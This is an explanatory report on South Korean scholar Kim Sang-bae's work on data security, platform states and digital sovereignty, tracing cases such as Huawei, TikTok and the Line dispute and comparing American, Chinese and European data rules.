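# Kim Sang-bae on data security, cross-border data flows and digital sovereignty

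## Who is Kim Sang-bae, and what has he written about data?

Kim Sang-bae (김상배, also spelled Sangbae Kim) is a South Korean political scientist who studies how digital technology changes relations between states. He teaches at Seoul National University and writes mostly in Korean. One of his subjects is data security (데이터 안보), which means treating data and access to it as a matter of national security.

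The issue arises because people in one country produce records that companies keep in another. According to *국경 간 데이터 이전에 관한 주요 쟁점과 대응 전략에 관한 연구* (A Study of Key Issues and Response Strategies for Cross-border Data Transfer), digital trade needs data to cross borders freely, yet many countries keep tightening their rules on transfers to protect personal information. Kim Jun-youn (2020), in *글로벌 데이터 거버넌스의 형성과 우리의 고민* (The Formation of Global Data Governance and Our Concerns), recounts that at the G20 summit in Osaka in June 2019, the United States objected to Chinese limits on moving data abroad, and China answered that each country's data sovereignty deserved respect. Kim Sang-bae writes about this dispute from the position of a middle power (중견국), a country such as Korea that cannot set the rules alone but can influence them.

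### Career

Kim earned a bachelor's degree in diplomacy from Seoul National University in 1989 and a master's in 1991. He received a doctorate in political science from Indiana University in 2000 and has been a professor in Seoul since 2003. In 2019 he became director of Seoul National University's Center for Future Warfare Studies (미래전연구센터). He was president of the Korean Association of International Studies in 2022, and in 2023 he became head of two more scholarly associations, for cyber security (한국사이버안보학회) and for information and world politics (정보세계정치학회).

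These details come from the biography that opens Kim (2024), *변화하는 국제정치와 디지털 패권의 미래* (Changing International Politics and the Future of Digital Hegemony), his slides for a software industry conference on 3 December 2024. The biography is the latest evidence that he held the directorship and the two presidencies, so he may have given them up since. His university department's list of recent publications includes a 2026 article by him.

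A short profile at The Cipher Brief, an American security news site, lists Kim's research interests as cyber security, digital diplomacy, US–China competition in information industries and Korea's middle-power diplomacy. The list doesn't include data, which he came to through those subjects over about fifteen years.

### From computer standards to data

Kim's 2007 book is about competition over technical standards in the computer industry. Its subtitle pairs Japan's computer makers with "Wintelism", a word made from Windows and Intel. In his 2024 lecture, Kim explains Wintelism as a symbol of structural power because Microsoft and Intel led the technology and the market for the whole industry. A manufacturer elsewhere could build excellent machines and still have to use another company's operating system and chip.

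His 2010 book is about networks in politics generally. His 2014 book, named after Arachne, the weaver of Greek myth, presents a network theory of world politics. The 2024 slides summarize his argument that power is shifting from the resources a state owns to its place in networks, and that the nation-state is giving way to a "network state". This matters for data because a country may own a lot of hardware and still depend on connections that someone else controls.

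Kim then applied the network theory to cyber security. *사이버 안보의 주변4망(網)과 한국* (Four Neighbouring Network-States and South Korea in Cyber Security), a 2017 article, deals with the power structure around Korea and the strategies open to a middle power inside it. He published the book *Virtual Spear and Mesh Shield* in 2018. In *사이버 안보의 진화* (The Evolution of Cyber Security), Kim (2023) explains that book's title through an old East Asian story about a merchant who sells both a spear that can pierce any shield and a shield that can stop any spear. In cyber security, he writes, the spears are invisible and very numerous, and the shield is a net full of holes.

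Data first appears in Kim's work as a target for theft. A slide on cyber attacks and data leaks in his late 2022 lecture, *사이버 안보의 진화*, covers two decades of cases (Kim, 2022). They include the Chinese operation Titan Rain against American military systems in 2003; the Flame malware, which he attributes to the United States and which targeted data in Iran in 2012; and North Korean thefts of weapons data from South Korean arms makers. Unlike the military cases, the 2015 hack of the US Office of Personnel Management exposed administrative records of a kind that every large employer keeps, including personnel information on senators and FBI agents.

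Suppliers of network equipment may also be able to reach data without breaking in, through hidden access points called back doors. Critics feared that equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications manufacturer, contained them. In his 2024 slides, Kim treats the dispute over Huawei as a turning point. He sees it as going beyond the older worry about military uses of civilian technology and becoming a problem of "cyber/data security" in an age of networks. His 2022 book on US–China digital competition belongs to this stage of his work.

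By the end of 2023 he had also changed his main metaphor. In *플랫폼 국가의 부상* (The Rise of the Platform State), Kim (2023) argues that the network metaphor, which had guided Korean middle-power strategy for a decade, presupposed a cooperative world. He now prefers the platform because countries are drawing closer within their own camps, while their openness to outsiders is in doubt. The essay's central term, the platform state (플랫폼 국가), means a state and its large digital platform companies acting as one complex. Data plays a larger role here than in the lecture on cyber attacks. The platforms keep accumulating data from their users' online transactions and become more dominant as they do.

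### Works that deal with data

None of the five books that Kim lists in his 2024 biography has "data" in its title. He has written about data in books on wider subjects, journal articles, short essays and lecture slides. The titles, years and publisher of the books below come from that biography.

- 『버추얼 창과 그물망 방패: 사이버 안보의 세계정치와 한국』 (Virtual Spear and Mesh Shield: The World Politics of Cyber Security and Korea), Hanul, 2018. Kim is the sole author. The book is about cyber security, and data comes under it as a target of attack.

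- 「데이터 안보와 디지털 패권경쟁」 (Data Security and Digital Hegemony Competition), in the journal 국가전략 (National Strategy) 26(2), Sejong Institute, 2020. The Sejong Institute has it as the first article of the summer issue. Its subtitle joins emerging security (신흥안보, small everyday risks that grow and combine until they become national security problems) with complex geopolitics (복합지정학, an approach that adds networks, private companies and ideas to the older study of territory and state power). Both are Kim's terms, and the attribution to him rests on them, since the institute's listing has no author's name beside the title. No other work on this list has data security in its title.

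- 『미중 디지털 패권경쟁: 기술-안보-권력의 복합지정학』 (US–China Digital Hegemony Competition: The Complex Geopolitics of Technology, Security and Power), Hanul, 2022. Kim is the sole author. He cites it in the platform essay for the rivalry between American and Chinese platform companies.

- 「사이버 안보의 진화: 복합지정학의 시각」, Institute for Peace and Unification Studies, Seoul National University, lecture slides 2022 and essay 2023. An English version of the essay exists as Kim (2023), *The Evolution of Cyber Security*. The slides are the more useful half for data, because of the list of thefts.

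- 「플랫폼 국가의 부상」 (The Rise of the Platform State), Software Policy & Research Institute, December 2023. Kim discusses TikTok, barriers to cross-border data flows and data localization in it, each briefly.

- 「플랫폼 지정학 시대의 중견국 전략: 한국의 디지털 플랫폼 전략이 주는 함의」 (Middle-Power Strategy in the Age of Platform Geopolitics: Implications of Korea's Digital Platform Strategy), 국가전략 29(4), 2023. This is the longer academic article behind the platform essay, and Kim cites it there for the essay's three main concepts.

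- 「변화하는 국제정치와 디지털 패권의 미래」, the conference slides of December 2024. Data security appears on the agenda of digital competition beside platform competition and data sovereignty, with cyber security as a separate heading.

- 「디지털 국가책략의 개념화」 (Conceptualizing Digital Statecraft), 국제정치논총 66(1), 2026, pages 343 to 388. Kim wrote it with Shin Seung-hyu (신승휴). The abstract of Kim and Shin, *디지털 국가책략의 개념화*, is about artificial intelligence and the arts of government, and the word "data" does not occur in it. It belongs here as the latest statement of the framework into which his remarks on data fit.

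Kim also wrote a related essay on economic security and technology alliances. It appeared in 2022 in *Trade & Security*, a periodical of 전략물자관리원, the Korean agency that handles export controls on strategic goods.

Kim's name is on two edited volumes, but a passage from either can be taken as his view only if he is named as the chapter's author. The first is *신흥 무대의 미중 경쟁* (US–China Competition in the Emerging Stage; Ha and Kim, 2018), published under the names of Ha Young-sun (하영선) and Kim. The second is *4차 산업혁명과 신흥 군사안보* (The Fourth Industrial Revolution and Emerging Military Security; Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2020), for which the library record lists Kim and eleven others. Hanul published both. Neither book's record includes chapter titles, so it is unclear whether either has a chapter on data and, if so, who wrote it.

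Anyone can read the 2022 and 2024 slides and the two 2023 essays online. For the 2017 and 2026 articles, this report relies on the abstracts. For the books, the other articles and the *Trade & Security* essay, it relies only on catalogue entries, contents pages and Kim's own references.

### The terms, applied to one set of records

Suppose a woman in Seoul uses a foreign company's app. The app logs her location through the day, and the company stores the log on a server in another country.

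Personal data protection concerns her rights against the company: whether she agreed to the logging, how long the company may keep the log, and who it may pass the log on to. These rights matter even when no hacker or foreign government is involved. Kim Jun-youn gives an example from February 2019, when the US government fined TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, 5.7 million dollars for illegally collecting personal information in the United States. Protecting personal data is harder across borders. *미·중 초국경 데이터 규제와 사이버안보 담론 비교* (A Comparison of US and Chinese Cross-border Data Regulation and Cyber Security Discourse) attributes this to the state's duty to protect its own citizens, which conflicts with questions of sovereignty when the service comes from abroad.

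Cyber security is the protection of computers and networks against attack. It has failed if an intruder copies or alters the woman's log on the server, or shuts the server down. Kim uses the term broadly. He writes that cyber attacks once meant hacking to disrupt a system, but have since become entangled with political, economic and military disputes and with future warfare.

Korean has two words for "security", a distinction English readers easily miss. 보안 (*boan*) is the protection of a system or a file, and 안보 (*anbo*) is the security of a nation. Data security in the second sense, 데이터 안보, can be at risk even when a company's server is secure and the company has followed every privacy rule. The government of the country where the server is located might order the company to hand over a log of its users' movements. One commuter's movements would be of little use to that government, but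 those of several million people, some of them soldiers or officials, could show where military bases are and who visits them. TikTok has faced complaints about both privacy and data security. It was fined in 2019 over its collection of personal information, and in 2023 Kim reported that the US government was objecting to the app on data security grounds.

Korean writers don't all mean the same thing by "data security". *미국과 중국의 정보우세 경쟁* (The US–China Competition for Information Superiority) treats it as close to a military capability, which a country must build to deter attacks on its infrastructure, its information and its people's thinking. Kim's use of the term covers more commerce, since his 2024 agenda places data security alongside competition between platforms.

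Cross-border data flows are movements of data between countries, or access to data from abroad. The log crosses a border when the phone sends it to the foreign server. If the company stored the log in Korea and an engineer opened it from another country, that would also count as a cross-border flow.

That second case shows the limit of data localization, a rule that a company must store or process data inside the country. Such a rule would bring the woman's log to a Korean data center, but it would not keep the engineer out unless it also restricted remote access. Localization can also harm security, according to Sheppard (2021) in *The Real National Security Concerns over Data Localization*, published by CSIS, a research institute in Washington. It can hinder cyber defense and information sharing by security agencies, and Sheppard thinks governments' national security arguments for it are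 often weak.

Data sovereignty is a state's claim to decide how data produced in its territory or by its people is kept, moved and used. Greenbaum (2023), reviewing a book on the subject in *Science*, defines it more narrowly as control over data produced within a country's borders. Under either definition, Korea could claim a say over the log, wherever the server is, because the woman made it in Seoul. If she flew to Tokyo for a week, only the wider definition would cover the data she produced there. A state can claim data sovereignty without adopting localization. It could use its authority to let the log leave freely or on conditions.

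Digital sovereignty is the wider claim to control over a country's data, platforms, infrastructure and AI. The library description of *Data sovereignty* (Chander and Sun, 2023), the book Greenbaum reviewed, defines it more briefly as "the exercise of control over the Internet". Kim uses the term more in relation to industry. He tells his 2024 audience that Korea has experience in defending its digital sovereignty, and points to a Korean word processor, a Korean search engine, data centers, a chip industry and the skill to build large AI models. For the woman in Seoul, digital sovereignty in this sense would depend on whether a Korean company offers an app she would rather use, and on whose computers the app runs.

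## How does data become a matter of national security in his account?

Kim argues that data becomes a matter of national security in stages. In his December 2024 lecture, he lists them on one line of a slide about AI: quantity turns into quality (양질전화), the issue becomes linked to others (이슈연계), and geopolitics follows. The stages draw on emerging security and complex geopolitics, ideas he had already applied to data in 2020. He explains the stages more fully in his April 2023 Tokyo keynote, *신흥 안보, 새 안보 패러다임의 부상* (Emerging Security: The Rise of a New Security Paradigm).

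### The three thresholds

Kim borrows the term "emerging" from complexity theory, where emergence means that many small interactions produce a large-scale order nobody planned. His examples in the Tokyo keynote are ants building enormous mounds and birds flying in formation without a leader. He thinks threats can form in the same way. Problems of everyday safety (안전), which a household or a company can handle, can grow into problems of national security (안보), which are a matter of life or death for the whole community. He counts data protection among the problems that can grow this way, along with pandemics, extreme weather and broken supply chains.

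Quantity turns into quality when a problem grows so much that it becomes a different kind of problem. Kim says that nobody talks about national security when one or two people, or even a whole village, catch the flu, but they do when it infects a whole country. He adds that if a hacker crashes his own computer, that is just bad luck for him, unless the computer runs part of the national infrastructure. This second example doesn't quite fit the word "quantity", since a single computer is enough if it runs something critical. For data, then, the threshold could depend on how many records someone can reach or on whose records they are. The sign of crossing it would be a harm that no ordinary record could do by itself, such as exposing where soldiers are stationed.

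Issue linkage means a problem in one field starts to cause problems in others, until the existing system can't cope. Covid began as a task for health officials and then disrupted the economy. With data, the sign of linkage would be that officials outside privacy and computer security start to act on data problems, for instance by restricting imports or blocking the sale of a company.

The last threshold is geopolitics, which the pandemic reached when states closed their borders and the great powers began to compete. A data dispute has reached this threshold when heads of government raise it with each other, or when one country presses its allies to take sides. Another sign is a rule based on a supplier's country of origin, regardless of what the supplier has done.

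Kim attaches no figures to any of these thresholds. The signs for data given here are inferences from his examples.

### Huawei, step by step

Huawei's 5G equipment fits the change from quantity to quality. A phone company that buys one foreign router takes an ordinary commercial risk, but 5G (fifth-generation mobile network) equipment runs through a whole country, so a back door in it could expose the traffic of millions of people. In his 2022 slides, Kim mentions this worry but doesn't say that anyone found a back door.

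Kim does show how attackers can get in through a trusted supplier. Attackers he links to Russia exploited a weakness in Orion, a program from the American company SolarWinds that governments and businesses use to monitor their networks. The operation ran from September 2019 to June 2020. According to the same slides, 66 percent of recent supply chain attacks targeted the suppliers' code. This makes the fear of compromised suppliers reasonable, but it isn't evidence against Huawei, and the SolarWinds attack came after the Huawei dispute had begun.

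The evidence for issue linkage is better. Kim writes that in the late 2010s cyber security became linked to the American effort to check China's technological catch-up, and Washington tied it to imports and exports. Huawei was one of several cases. American officials warned about drones from the Chinese maker DJI and restricted Chinese makers of surveillance cameras. In 2018 the US committee that reviews foreign investments stopped the Chinese firm Ant Financial from buying MoneyGram, a money-transfer company. In 2019 the government ordered a Chinese games company to sell Grindr, a dating app for sexual minorities. By then, access to Americans' data had become part of trade and investment policy.

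Data security soon became a geopolitical issue. The United States pressed its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, to ban Huawei products, and Japan, Germany and France joined in. Kim says this coalition began to weaken at the end of February 2019 but drew together again during the Hong Kong protests and the pandemic. He writes that an American strategy report for the Indo-Pacific in June 2019 treated the Huawei affair as Chinese hybrid warfare, which mixes military and civilian means. In August 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo promoted the "Clean Network", a program to keep important data and networks out of the Chinese Communist Party's reach. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, responded in September with a global data security initiative, which stated that every state has the right and the responsibility to protect data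 bearing on its security, economy and social stability.

The Huawei case therefore provides evidence with specific dates for linkage and geopolitics, but little for the first step. Kim gives no count of incidents involving Huawei that shows them rising past a threshold.

In 2024, Kim contrasted the Huawei affair with disputes between the United States and Japan in the 1990s over Japanese chips in American missiles and Japanese technology for making submarines quieter. Huawei sold civilian equipment to civilian phone companies, and the concern was the data passing through it.

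### Why territory and armies are not enough

Classical geopolitics explains conflict by territory, distance and military strength. A government can learn little from these factors about a base station that a private company bought legally and installed in an allied country.

Complex geopolitics also takes the network itself into account. In his 2023 essay on cyber security, Kim argues that the network's gaps favor attackers, but that an attack can also come back to harm whoever launched it. Private actors matter too, including hackers and the companies that run the systems. He even counts malicious software as an actor, because it spreads and does damage without a person directing each step. This last claim is the most debatable, because somebody wrote the software, and a government that wants to deter the next attack still has to find that person.

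Kim keeps the older geopolitics in his account. In the Tokyo keynote, he says that military threats remain more pressing in Northeast Asia than in Europe, so new dangers there arise among states that already distrust each other. But he rejects going back to the way people saw the region one or two hundred years ago. In the case of data, rivalry between states helps explain why Washington singled out a Chinese supplier, and the network explains why a phone company's purchase could matter there at all.

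### Securitization, and how TikTok fits

Kim also adds ideas as a factor, drawing on the Copenhagen School, a group of European scholars who changed the study of security around 1990. Their main concept is securitization, the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a security threat. This happens partly through speech. When a president calls an app a threat to the nation, the statement helps make a ban seem normal.

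Kim thinks this matters more for emerging threats because they lie in the future and are hard to see. He adds in the 2023 essay that investigators often can't establish cause and effect after a cyber attack, so the story about who did it becomes important. He still treats the threats as real, saying in Tokyo that discussion of new dangers ran ahead of events thirty years ago but that the dangers are now occurring.

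TikTok shows how data can become a national security matter without any suspected back door, since users give the app their data through ordinary use. Kim's 2022 slides place it on the same page as Huawei, under supply-chain security and import restrictions. The quantity of data comes from the number of users. TikTok also became linked to foreign investment when American officials investigated its Chinese owner ByteDance's purchase of Musical.ly, another video app. The app had changed little by 2024, but in that year's slides Kim attaches it to a different policy problem, listing it among AI products and services that governments restrict for economic security. He also notes the law against it that the United States passed that year.

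### Where AI comes in

On the same 2024 slide, Kim calls the security of AI technology a potential point of conflict between the United States and China, with an arrow leading to data security. He lists data security first among the problems involved, before cyber security and "cognitive security", which concerns the manipulation of what people believe. He attributes the conflict to the different ways countries talk about these dangers. One government may speak of economic security and another of the stability of its regime.

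The slide doesn't explain how AI endangers data, but two other Korean researchers, Kim Jun-youn and Park Gangmin, do in *인공지능(AI)과 신흥기술안보, 그리고 데이터안보* (AI, Emerging Technology Security and Data Security, 2024). They recount that sensitive information leaked from Samsung's semiconductor division within 20 days of the company allowing its staff to use ChatGPT. Engineers caused the leak themselves, without any break-in, by pasting in source code to check it for errors and by using the chatbot to turn a transcript into meeting minutes. They also describe model inversion, an attack that extracts part of the data used to train a model.

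Kim Jun-youn and Park use their own theory, based on evolutionary economics. In Kim Sang-bae's scheme, the Samsung leak would still be a safety problem at one company. It would approach the first threshold if engineers across the Korean chip industry were giving designs to the same foreign provider, and linkage would follow if officials responded with export controls. In the 2024 lecture, Kim Sang-bae asks, but does not answer, what would happen to Korea if there were an "AI affair" (인공지능 사태) like the Huawei affair.

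### Does the sequence predict anything?

Kim explains only loosely how data becomes a matter of national security, and this is partly deliberate. In Tokyo, he describes emerging threats as "X-events", extreme events outside the 95 or 99 percent of cases for which planners normally prepare, such as the Fukushima nuclear accident. A theory of such events can't be expected to predict when they will happen.

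In the same keynote, Kim adds two claims that make the sequence harder to test. He says that thresholds fall when several problems become entangled, so a crisis starts more easily. He also says that influence can run downward, as when war or rivalry between great powers brings out dormant dangers. Both claims are plausible, and the second describes Huawei better than a simple upward sequence does, because the rivalry with China seems to have made the back doors an urgent concern. But if thresholds can move and the process can also start from the top, almost any order of events will fit the account.

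In Japan, data became a security matter from the top down. Suzuki Kazuto of the University of Tokyo, the other keynote speaker that day, described the national security strategy that the Japanese cabinet adopted in December 2022. He said that protecting data was an important theme of Japan's economic security policy, because data that passes to other countries can make Japan more vulnerable. He observed that this approach brought new problems into the framework of traditional security, and suggested that it might differ from Kim's account.

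*The Politics and Governance of Non-Traditional Security*, an article in *International Studies Quarterly*, raises the more general objection that research on securitization has done little to explain why outcomes differ so much between places and periods. The article isn't about Kim, but the objection applies to the Huawei case, where American allies heard similar warnings and did not all respond alike. Kim notes these divisions, but a reader in 2018 could not have used his three steps to predict which ally would hesitate.

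The best evidence for Kim Sang-bae's account comes from outside the US–China rivalry. Line, a messaging app widely used in Japan, was developed by the Korean company Naver. As SeungJung Kim recounts in the op-ed *Unstoppable data war in the information age*, personal data leaked from Line, and the Japanese government then cited national security in demanding that Naver sell its stake. Many Koreans saw this as an attempt to seize a Korean product, and it revived memories of Japanese colonial rule. An opinion column is weak evidence of exactly what Tokyo demanded, but the events follow the order Kim Sang-bae describes, from a leak to a question of ownership to a dispute between two states, both American allies.

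Kim came close to anticipating the Line dispute. In the discussion after his Tokyo keynote, before the dispute began, he answered a question about relations between Korea and Japan by warning that conflict over "soft" security issues could provoke a "hard" confrontation where none had existed. He mentioned cyber and digital security as a current source of such worries. He did not name a company or a kind of incident, and the Line dispute stayed well short of a military confrontation. This suggests that a government can use the sequence to decide where to look, but not to predict what will happen there.

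### Threat or protectionism?

A government can also call foreign companies a danger to the nation's data in order to shelter its own. Qu and Zhou, in *Digital Industrial Policy through Data Security*, ask whether China is doing this as industrial policy and national security merge. *International Trade Law in the Age of Data Securitization*, a recent article in the *Journal of World Trade*, examines the security exceptions in trade agreements and finds that the more freedom a state has to decide what threatens it, the less its trading partners can rely on the rules.

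Kim's three steps don't show which motive is behind a dispute. A dispute over an invented threat could go through the linkage and geopolitics steps just as a dispute over a real one would, because both steps concern how governments react.

His best reply is the idea of over-securitization (과잉안보화). He says in Tokyo that treating an issue as a security matter is fine to an appropriate degree, but that many issues go past it and alarming rumors follow, as they did with radiation and Covid. He doesn't provide a way to measure the appropriate degree, and he concedes that it is hard to establish objectively whether such rumors are true. His 2022 slides list both concern about Chinese equipment and the wish to hold back a competitor as American motives, and he sees no need to choose between them. He is probably right, since a state can have a real fear and a commercial interest at once.

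An April 2021 Brookings report, *"사이버 강대국"으로서의 중국* (China as a "Cyber Great Power"), compares what Chinese officials and companies tell foreigners about information technology with what they say at home. It finds that the message to foreigners is less than candid and that they treat technical standards at home as a means of consolidating power. This makes the suspicion of Huawei easier to understand, but it doesn't show that any particular piece of equipment leaked data.

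The trade law article suggests a more useful test. Its proposals for cooperation include safeguards on governments' access to data that companies hold and more openness about regulations. For Huawei, the test would start with what data Chinese authorities can order the company to hand over and whether its equipment would let it comply. A restriction that blocked this access would have a security purpose anyone could check, while one that excluded Chinese equipment even where such access was impossible would look more like protection for competing manufacturers.

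## How does he compare the American, Chinese and European approaches?

Governments that worry about Huawei's equipment are partly worried that the company might do what Beijing asks. In his December 2023 essay, Kim finds that governments and technology companies more generally are growing closer, in the United States as well as in China.

### Why states and platforms need each other

A digital platform is an online place where people trade, talk or search under rules set by the company that runs it. It becomes more valuable as more people join, which economists call a network effect. Kim argues that this effect, together with the data that platforms accumulate, lets people at a few headquarters make decisions for users all over the world. If a company in Silicon Valley or Shenzhen censors a keyword, the decision affects people in other countries, whose governments may have little control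 over it.

Kim thinks a state and its platform companies become a platform state through a bargain. Governments have intervened more in their economies since the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, and they want platform companies to serve national goals. The companies increasingly go along with this in return for support abroad and privileged access to data and markets at home. Kim thinks research in economics and business misses this bargain because it usually treats regulators and platforms as opponents.

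Kim calls the rivalry between such complexes platform geopolitics (플랫폼 지정학). The United States and China compete over who profits from platforms, who writes the rules, and who gains leverage from controlling or accessing data.

Much of this theory comes from Steve Rolf and Seth Schindler, whose 2022 article on "state platform capitalism" Kim cites. They develop it at greater length in *State Platform Capitalism* (2025), where they describe LOGINK, a Chinese system that ports use to manage cargo and share shipping data. American officials fear that Beijing could use this data to disrupt an enemy's trade, although they don't allege that it has done so. Rolf and Schindler accept that states and platform companies also clash, but consider these clashes minor compared with the two sides' shared interests.

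That may be too simple for Chinese companies abroad. Gao and Chen (2025), in *The Geopolitics of Transnational Data Governance*, summarize research by Yang and Li, who found that Alibaba and Tencent's cloud businesses won acceptance in Southeast Asia by separating themselves from their home state's control and fitting into local regulatory systems. If Yang and Li are right, a Chinese company's nationality does not reliably show who can access the data on its servers.

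### The three variables

Kim distinguishes the American and Chinese platform states by three variables: state institutions, platform companies based in one country but operating worldwide, and relations with domestic and global finance. He doesn't discuss each variable in turn in the essay, but some of the missing examples are in his chapter on platform competition during the pandemic, which a student at Jeju National University translated into Chinese in 2022.

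The Chinese state steers companies more directly than the American state does. In 2017 China's science ministry divided AI work among the leading firms, assigning driverless cars to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech recognition to iFlytek. In the United States, private companies led the work and built systems that outside developers could join.

The companies also started from different positions. American platforms already had a world market, and by 2019 Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 55 percent of the global market for cloud computing, in which customers rent storage and processing on a provider's servers. Chinese companies first grew in a large home market, from which Beijing had excluded many American rivals, and later expanded abroad.

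On finance, Kim writes that the United States combines its platforms with private venture and financial capital, while China supports expansion abroad with state-backed finance and public–private partnerships. His main example is the Digital Silk Road, the part of China's Belt and Road program that pays for digital infrastructure in other countries. The chapter also cites Alipay, Alibaba's payment service, but this example is less clear. Alipay built partnerships covering 1.2 billion people in nine countries, partly by buying stakes in local payment companies, which looks more like ordinary commercial expansion.

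Overall, Kim contrasts the United States, which regulates its platforms loosely at home and intervenes more and more abroad on their behalf, with China, which regulates its platforms strictly at home and expands abroad through state-backed commerce. In his 2024 lecture, he expected the second Trump administration to be "hard outside, soft inside" (외강내유), with tough sanctions on China and light rules for big technology companies.

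Kim's account of the American approach holds up fairly well. IE University's *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty* notes that the United States has no federal privacy law and is unlikely to get one, though it also reports more government and court oversight under President Biden. Korea itself provides evidence of American intervention abroad. Lee (2025), in *Digital Regulation Is No Longer Just Domestic Policy*, describes a Korean bill that would put special duties on dominant platforms and borrows its structure from EU law. The bill led to a clash with Washington. According to CSIS's *Where Sovereignty Meets Statecraft*, the US Trade Representative reportedly canceled a meeting with Korean officials over Seoul's digital regulations and its actions against American companies. Korea is a US ally, so rivalry with China can't fully explain American intervention.

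China's strict domestic regulation sometimes has the same purpose as American policy. Liang and Li (2025), in *Geopolitics in Platform Governance*, compare Beijing's action against Didi Chuxing, a Chinese ride-hailing company, with Washington's attempt to ban TikTok. They find that national security and economic competitiveness drove both.

### Barriers to data and the split internet

Kim writes that platform states put up digital trade barriers against data crossing borders. He makes the claim about platform states in general and gives no examples in the essay.

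In the earlier chapter, he had written that the United States defended cross-border data flows because its large data companies benefited from them, while China treated data as a national asset and restricted its export in principle. He wrote that China also required American cloud companies to set up a joint venture with a Chinese partner, to which they often transferred technology, while Alibaba faced no such condition in the United States.

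Kim's own examples suggest that this difference was already shrinking in 2020. That August, the cloud part of the Clean Network program aimed to keep citizens' personal information and vaccine research off servers run by Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and other Chinese companies. China was drafting a data security law at the time and added a clause allowing it to retaliate against countries that discriminated against it over data.

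He worries that these barriers could lead to a split internet (분할인터넷), a network divided by alliance and ideology. In his 2022 essay for *Trade & Security*, he cites former Google chairman Eric Schmidt's 2018 prediction that there would be one internet led by the United States and another led by China. Countries would use their camp's half, and Korea might have to choose. As evidence, Kim points to data localization, divided chip supply chains, separate shopping and payment systems, and different rules on censorship.

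These are good reasons to expect online services to differ more from country to country. They are weaker evidence for two separate networks, since a Korean company can store data at home and still exchange messages with both China and the United States. Kim's own theory also gives reason to doubt a complete split, because he says that platform states gain influence by connecting other countries to their systems and so don't aim at self-sufficiency. Rolf and Schindler likewise contrast today's rivalry, which takes place inside shared networks, with the largely isolated economic blocs of the Cold War.

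The global data economy may also be splitting into three parts rather than two. Arner, Castellano and Selga (2023), in *The Transnational Data Governance Problem*, trace its breakup to the irreconcilable positions of the United States, China and the European Union.

### Where Europe fits

Kim says little about the EU. In the December 2023 essay, he mentions it alongside the United States as a regulator trying to strengthen its control over powerful platforms. In the 2024 lecture, he presents it as the third party in an "asymmetrical" contest over AI and its rules, but doesn't say which of the competing security concerns is Europe's. The 2022 book could contain a fuller comparison, though its title mentions only the United States and China.

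The EU is hard to place in his scheme because he defines a platform state by its partnership with large platform companies, and he locates nearly all of these in the United States and China. The EU has strong regulatory institutions but no comparable companies to support abroad, and it mostly regulates foreign platforms.

The EU's rules on sending personal data abroad therefore appear here as background and are not part of Kim's account. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, also covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it. Companies may send personal data freely to a country whose protection the European Commission has judged adequate, as it did for South Korea in December 2021. Otherwise they normally need safeguards, such as a standard contract that binds the recipient, though there are narrow exceptions. The principle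 is that people should keep essentially the same protection when their data goes abroad.

Kim Jun-youn reads the GDPR as a way for Europe not only to protect rights but also to defend its data sovereignty in a market that Google and Facebook dominate. Companies that break it face fines of up to 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide sales, whichever is higher. *Diverging Data Strategies of the United States, China, and the EU* calls the European approach "data mutualism", the American one "data liberalism" and the Chinese one "digital protectionism".

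Data transfers from the EU to the United States show why Europe doesn't simply belong to an American camp. In her comparison of American and Chinese rules, Kayeon Lee recounts how the Safe Harbor agreement of 2000 became invalid after revelations that American intelligence agencies had monitored users through large technology companies' servers. The EU's Court of Justice struck down its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020. The European Commission approved a third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to it in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. Data can move to American companies that join the framework, but the arrangement depends on European judges accepting the limits on American surveillance.

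In 2013 Microsoft refused to give US investigators emails in a drug case because it stored them in Dublin. The CLOUD Act of 2018 settled the dispute by letting American authorities demand data from American providers wherever they keep it. Free data flows therefore benefit the American state as well as American companies, since more of the world's data ends up with providers that American law can reach. This fits Kim's idea of a bargain between state and platform, although he doesn't make this point about the CLOUD Act in the essay.

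### TikTok's change of ownership

In August 2020 the Trump administration ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American assets. ByteDance negotiated with the software company Oracle and the retailer Walmart. China then added recommendation algorithms and other technologies to its list of restricted exports, and the sale met difficulties. Kim reports that the pressure eased under President Biden.

The dispute over TikTok returned in 2024, when Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell the app or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement. In January 2026 TikTok's American business moved to a joint venture in which Oracle and other investors hold the majority and ByteDance keeps just under 20 percent.

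Both governments behaved as one would expect from Kim's theory. Washington used its power over the market to change who owned a foreign platform, and Beijing used export controls to gain a say in a private company's sale. Rolf and Schindler add that the law helps keep American digital media in the hands of companies such as Meta and Google.

The outcome also weakens the contrast between an open United States and a closed China. China had told American cloud companies to work through a local partner, and the United States has now made a Chinese company accept local control as a condition of staying.

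*Beyond the Ban* (Cristiano and Monsees, 2025) examines how the EU and the United States justified their measures against TikTok. According to Gao and Chen's summary of the findings, the EU cited privacy and fundamental rights, while the United States cited national security and the risk from China. Kim's two-country comparison leaves little room for this difference.

### China's data export rules

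According to Kayeon Lee, two articles of China's 2021 Data Security Law promote data flows across borders, while others provide for export controls and forbid anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or police force without official approval.

In March 2024 the Chinese internet regulator relaxed its rules on sending data abroad for ordinary business. Most companies can now send the non-sensitive personal information of fewer than 100,000 people abroad in a year without a government procedure. They need a standard contract or certification for 100,000 to one million people, and a state security assessment for more than one million. They also still need an assessment to send "important data", a category that covers information affecting national security or the economy.

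In an article that Gao and Chen summarize, Su and Zhang call China's approach "adaptive sovereignty", meaning that Beijing keeps its claim to control data but opens up selectively. China therefore remains the stricter country in Kim's comparison, but it has not simply kept raising barriers since 2024.

### Is the United States still the champion of free data flows?

The United States began making exceptions several years before Kim's essay. In September 2020, Kwon reported in *US "Free Movement with Allies Except China"* that Washington wanted to change an Asia-Pacific data-transfer system so that it could exchange data with allies and keep China out.

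A larger change came in October 2023, two months before the essay appeared, when the United States withdrew its proposals on cross-border data flows at the World Trade Organization. It had long wanted binding commitments against data localization, but now preferred looser agreements with like-minded countries on "trusted data flows". Sukumar and Basu describe this change in the journal issue that Gao and Chen edited, and explain it largely by fear of China. Without binding commitments, Washington had more freedom to restrict data going to China.

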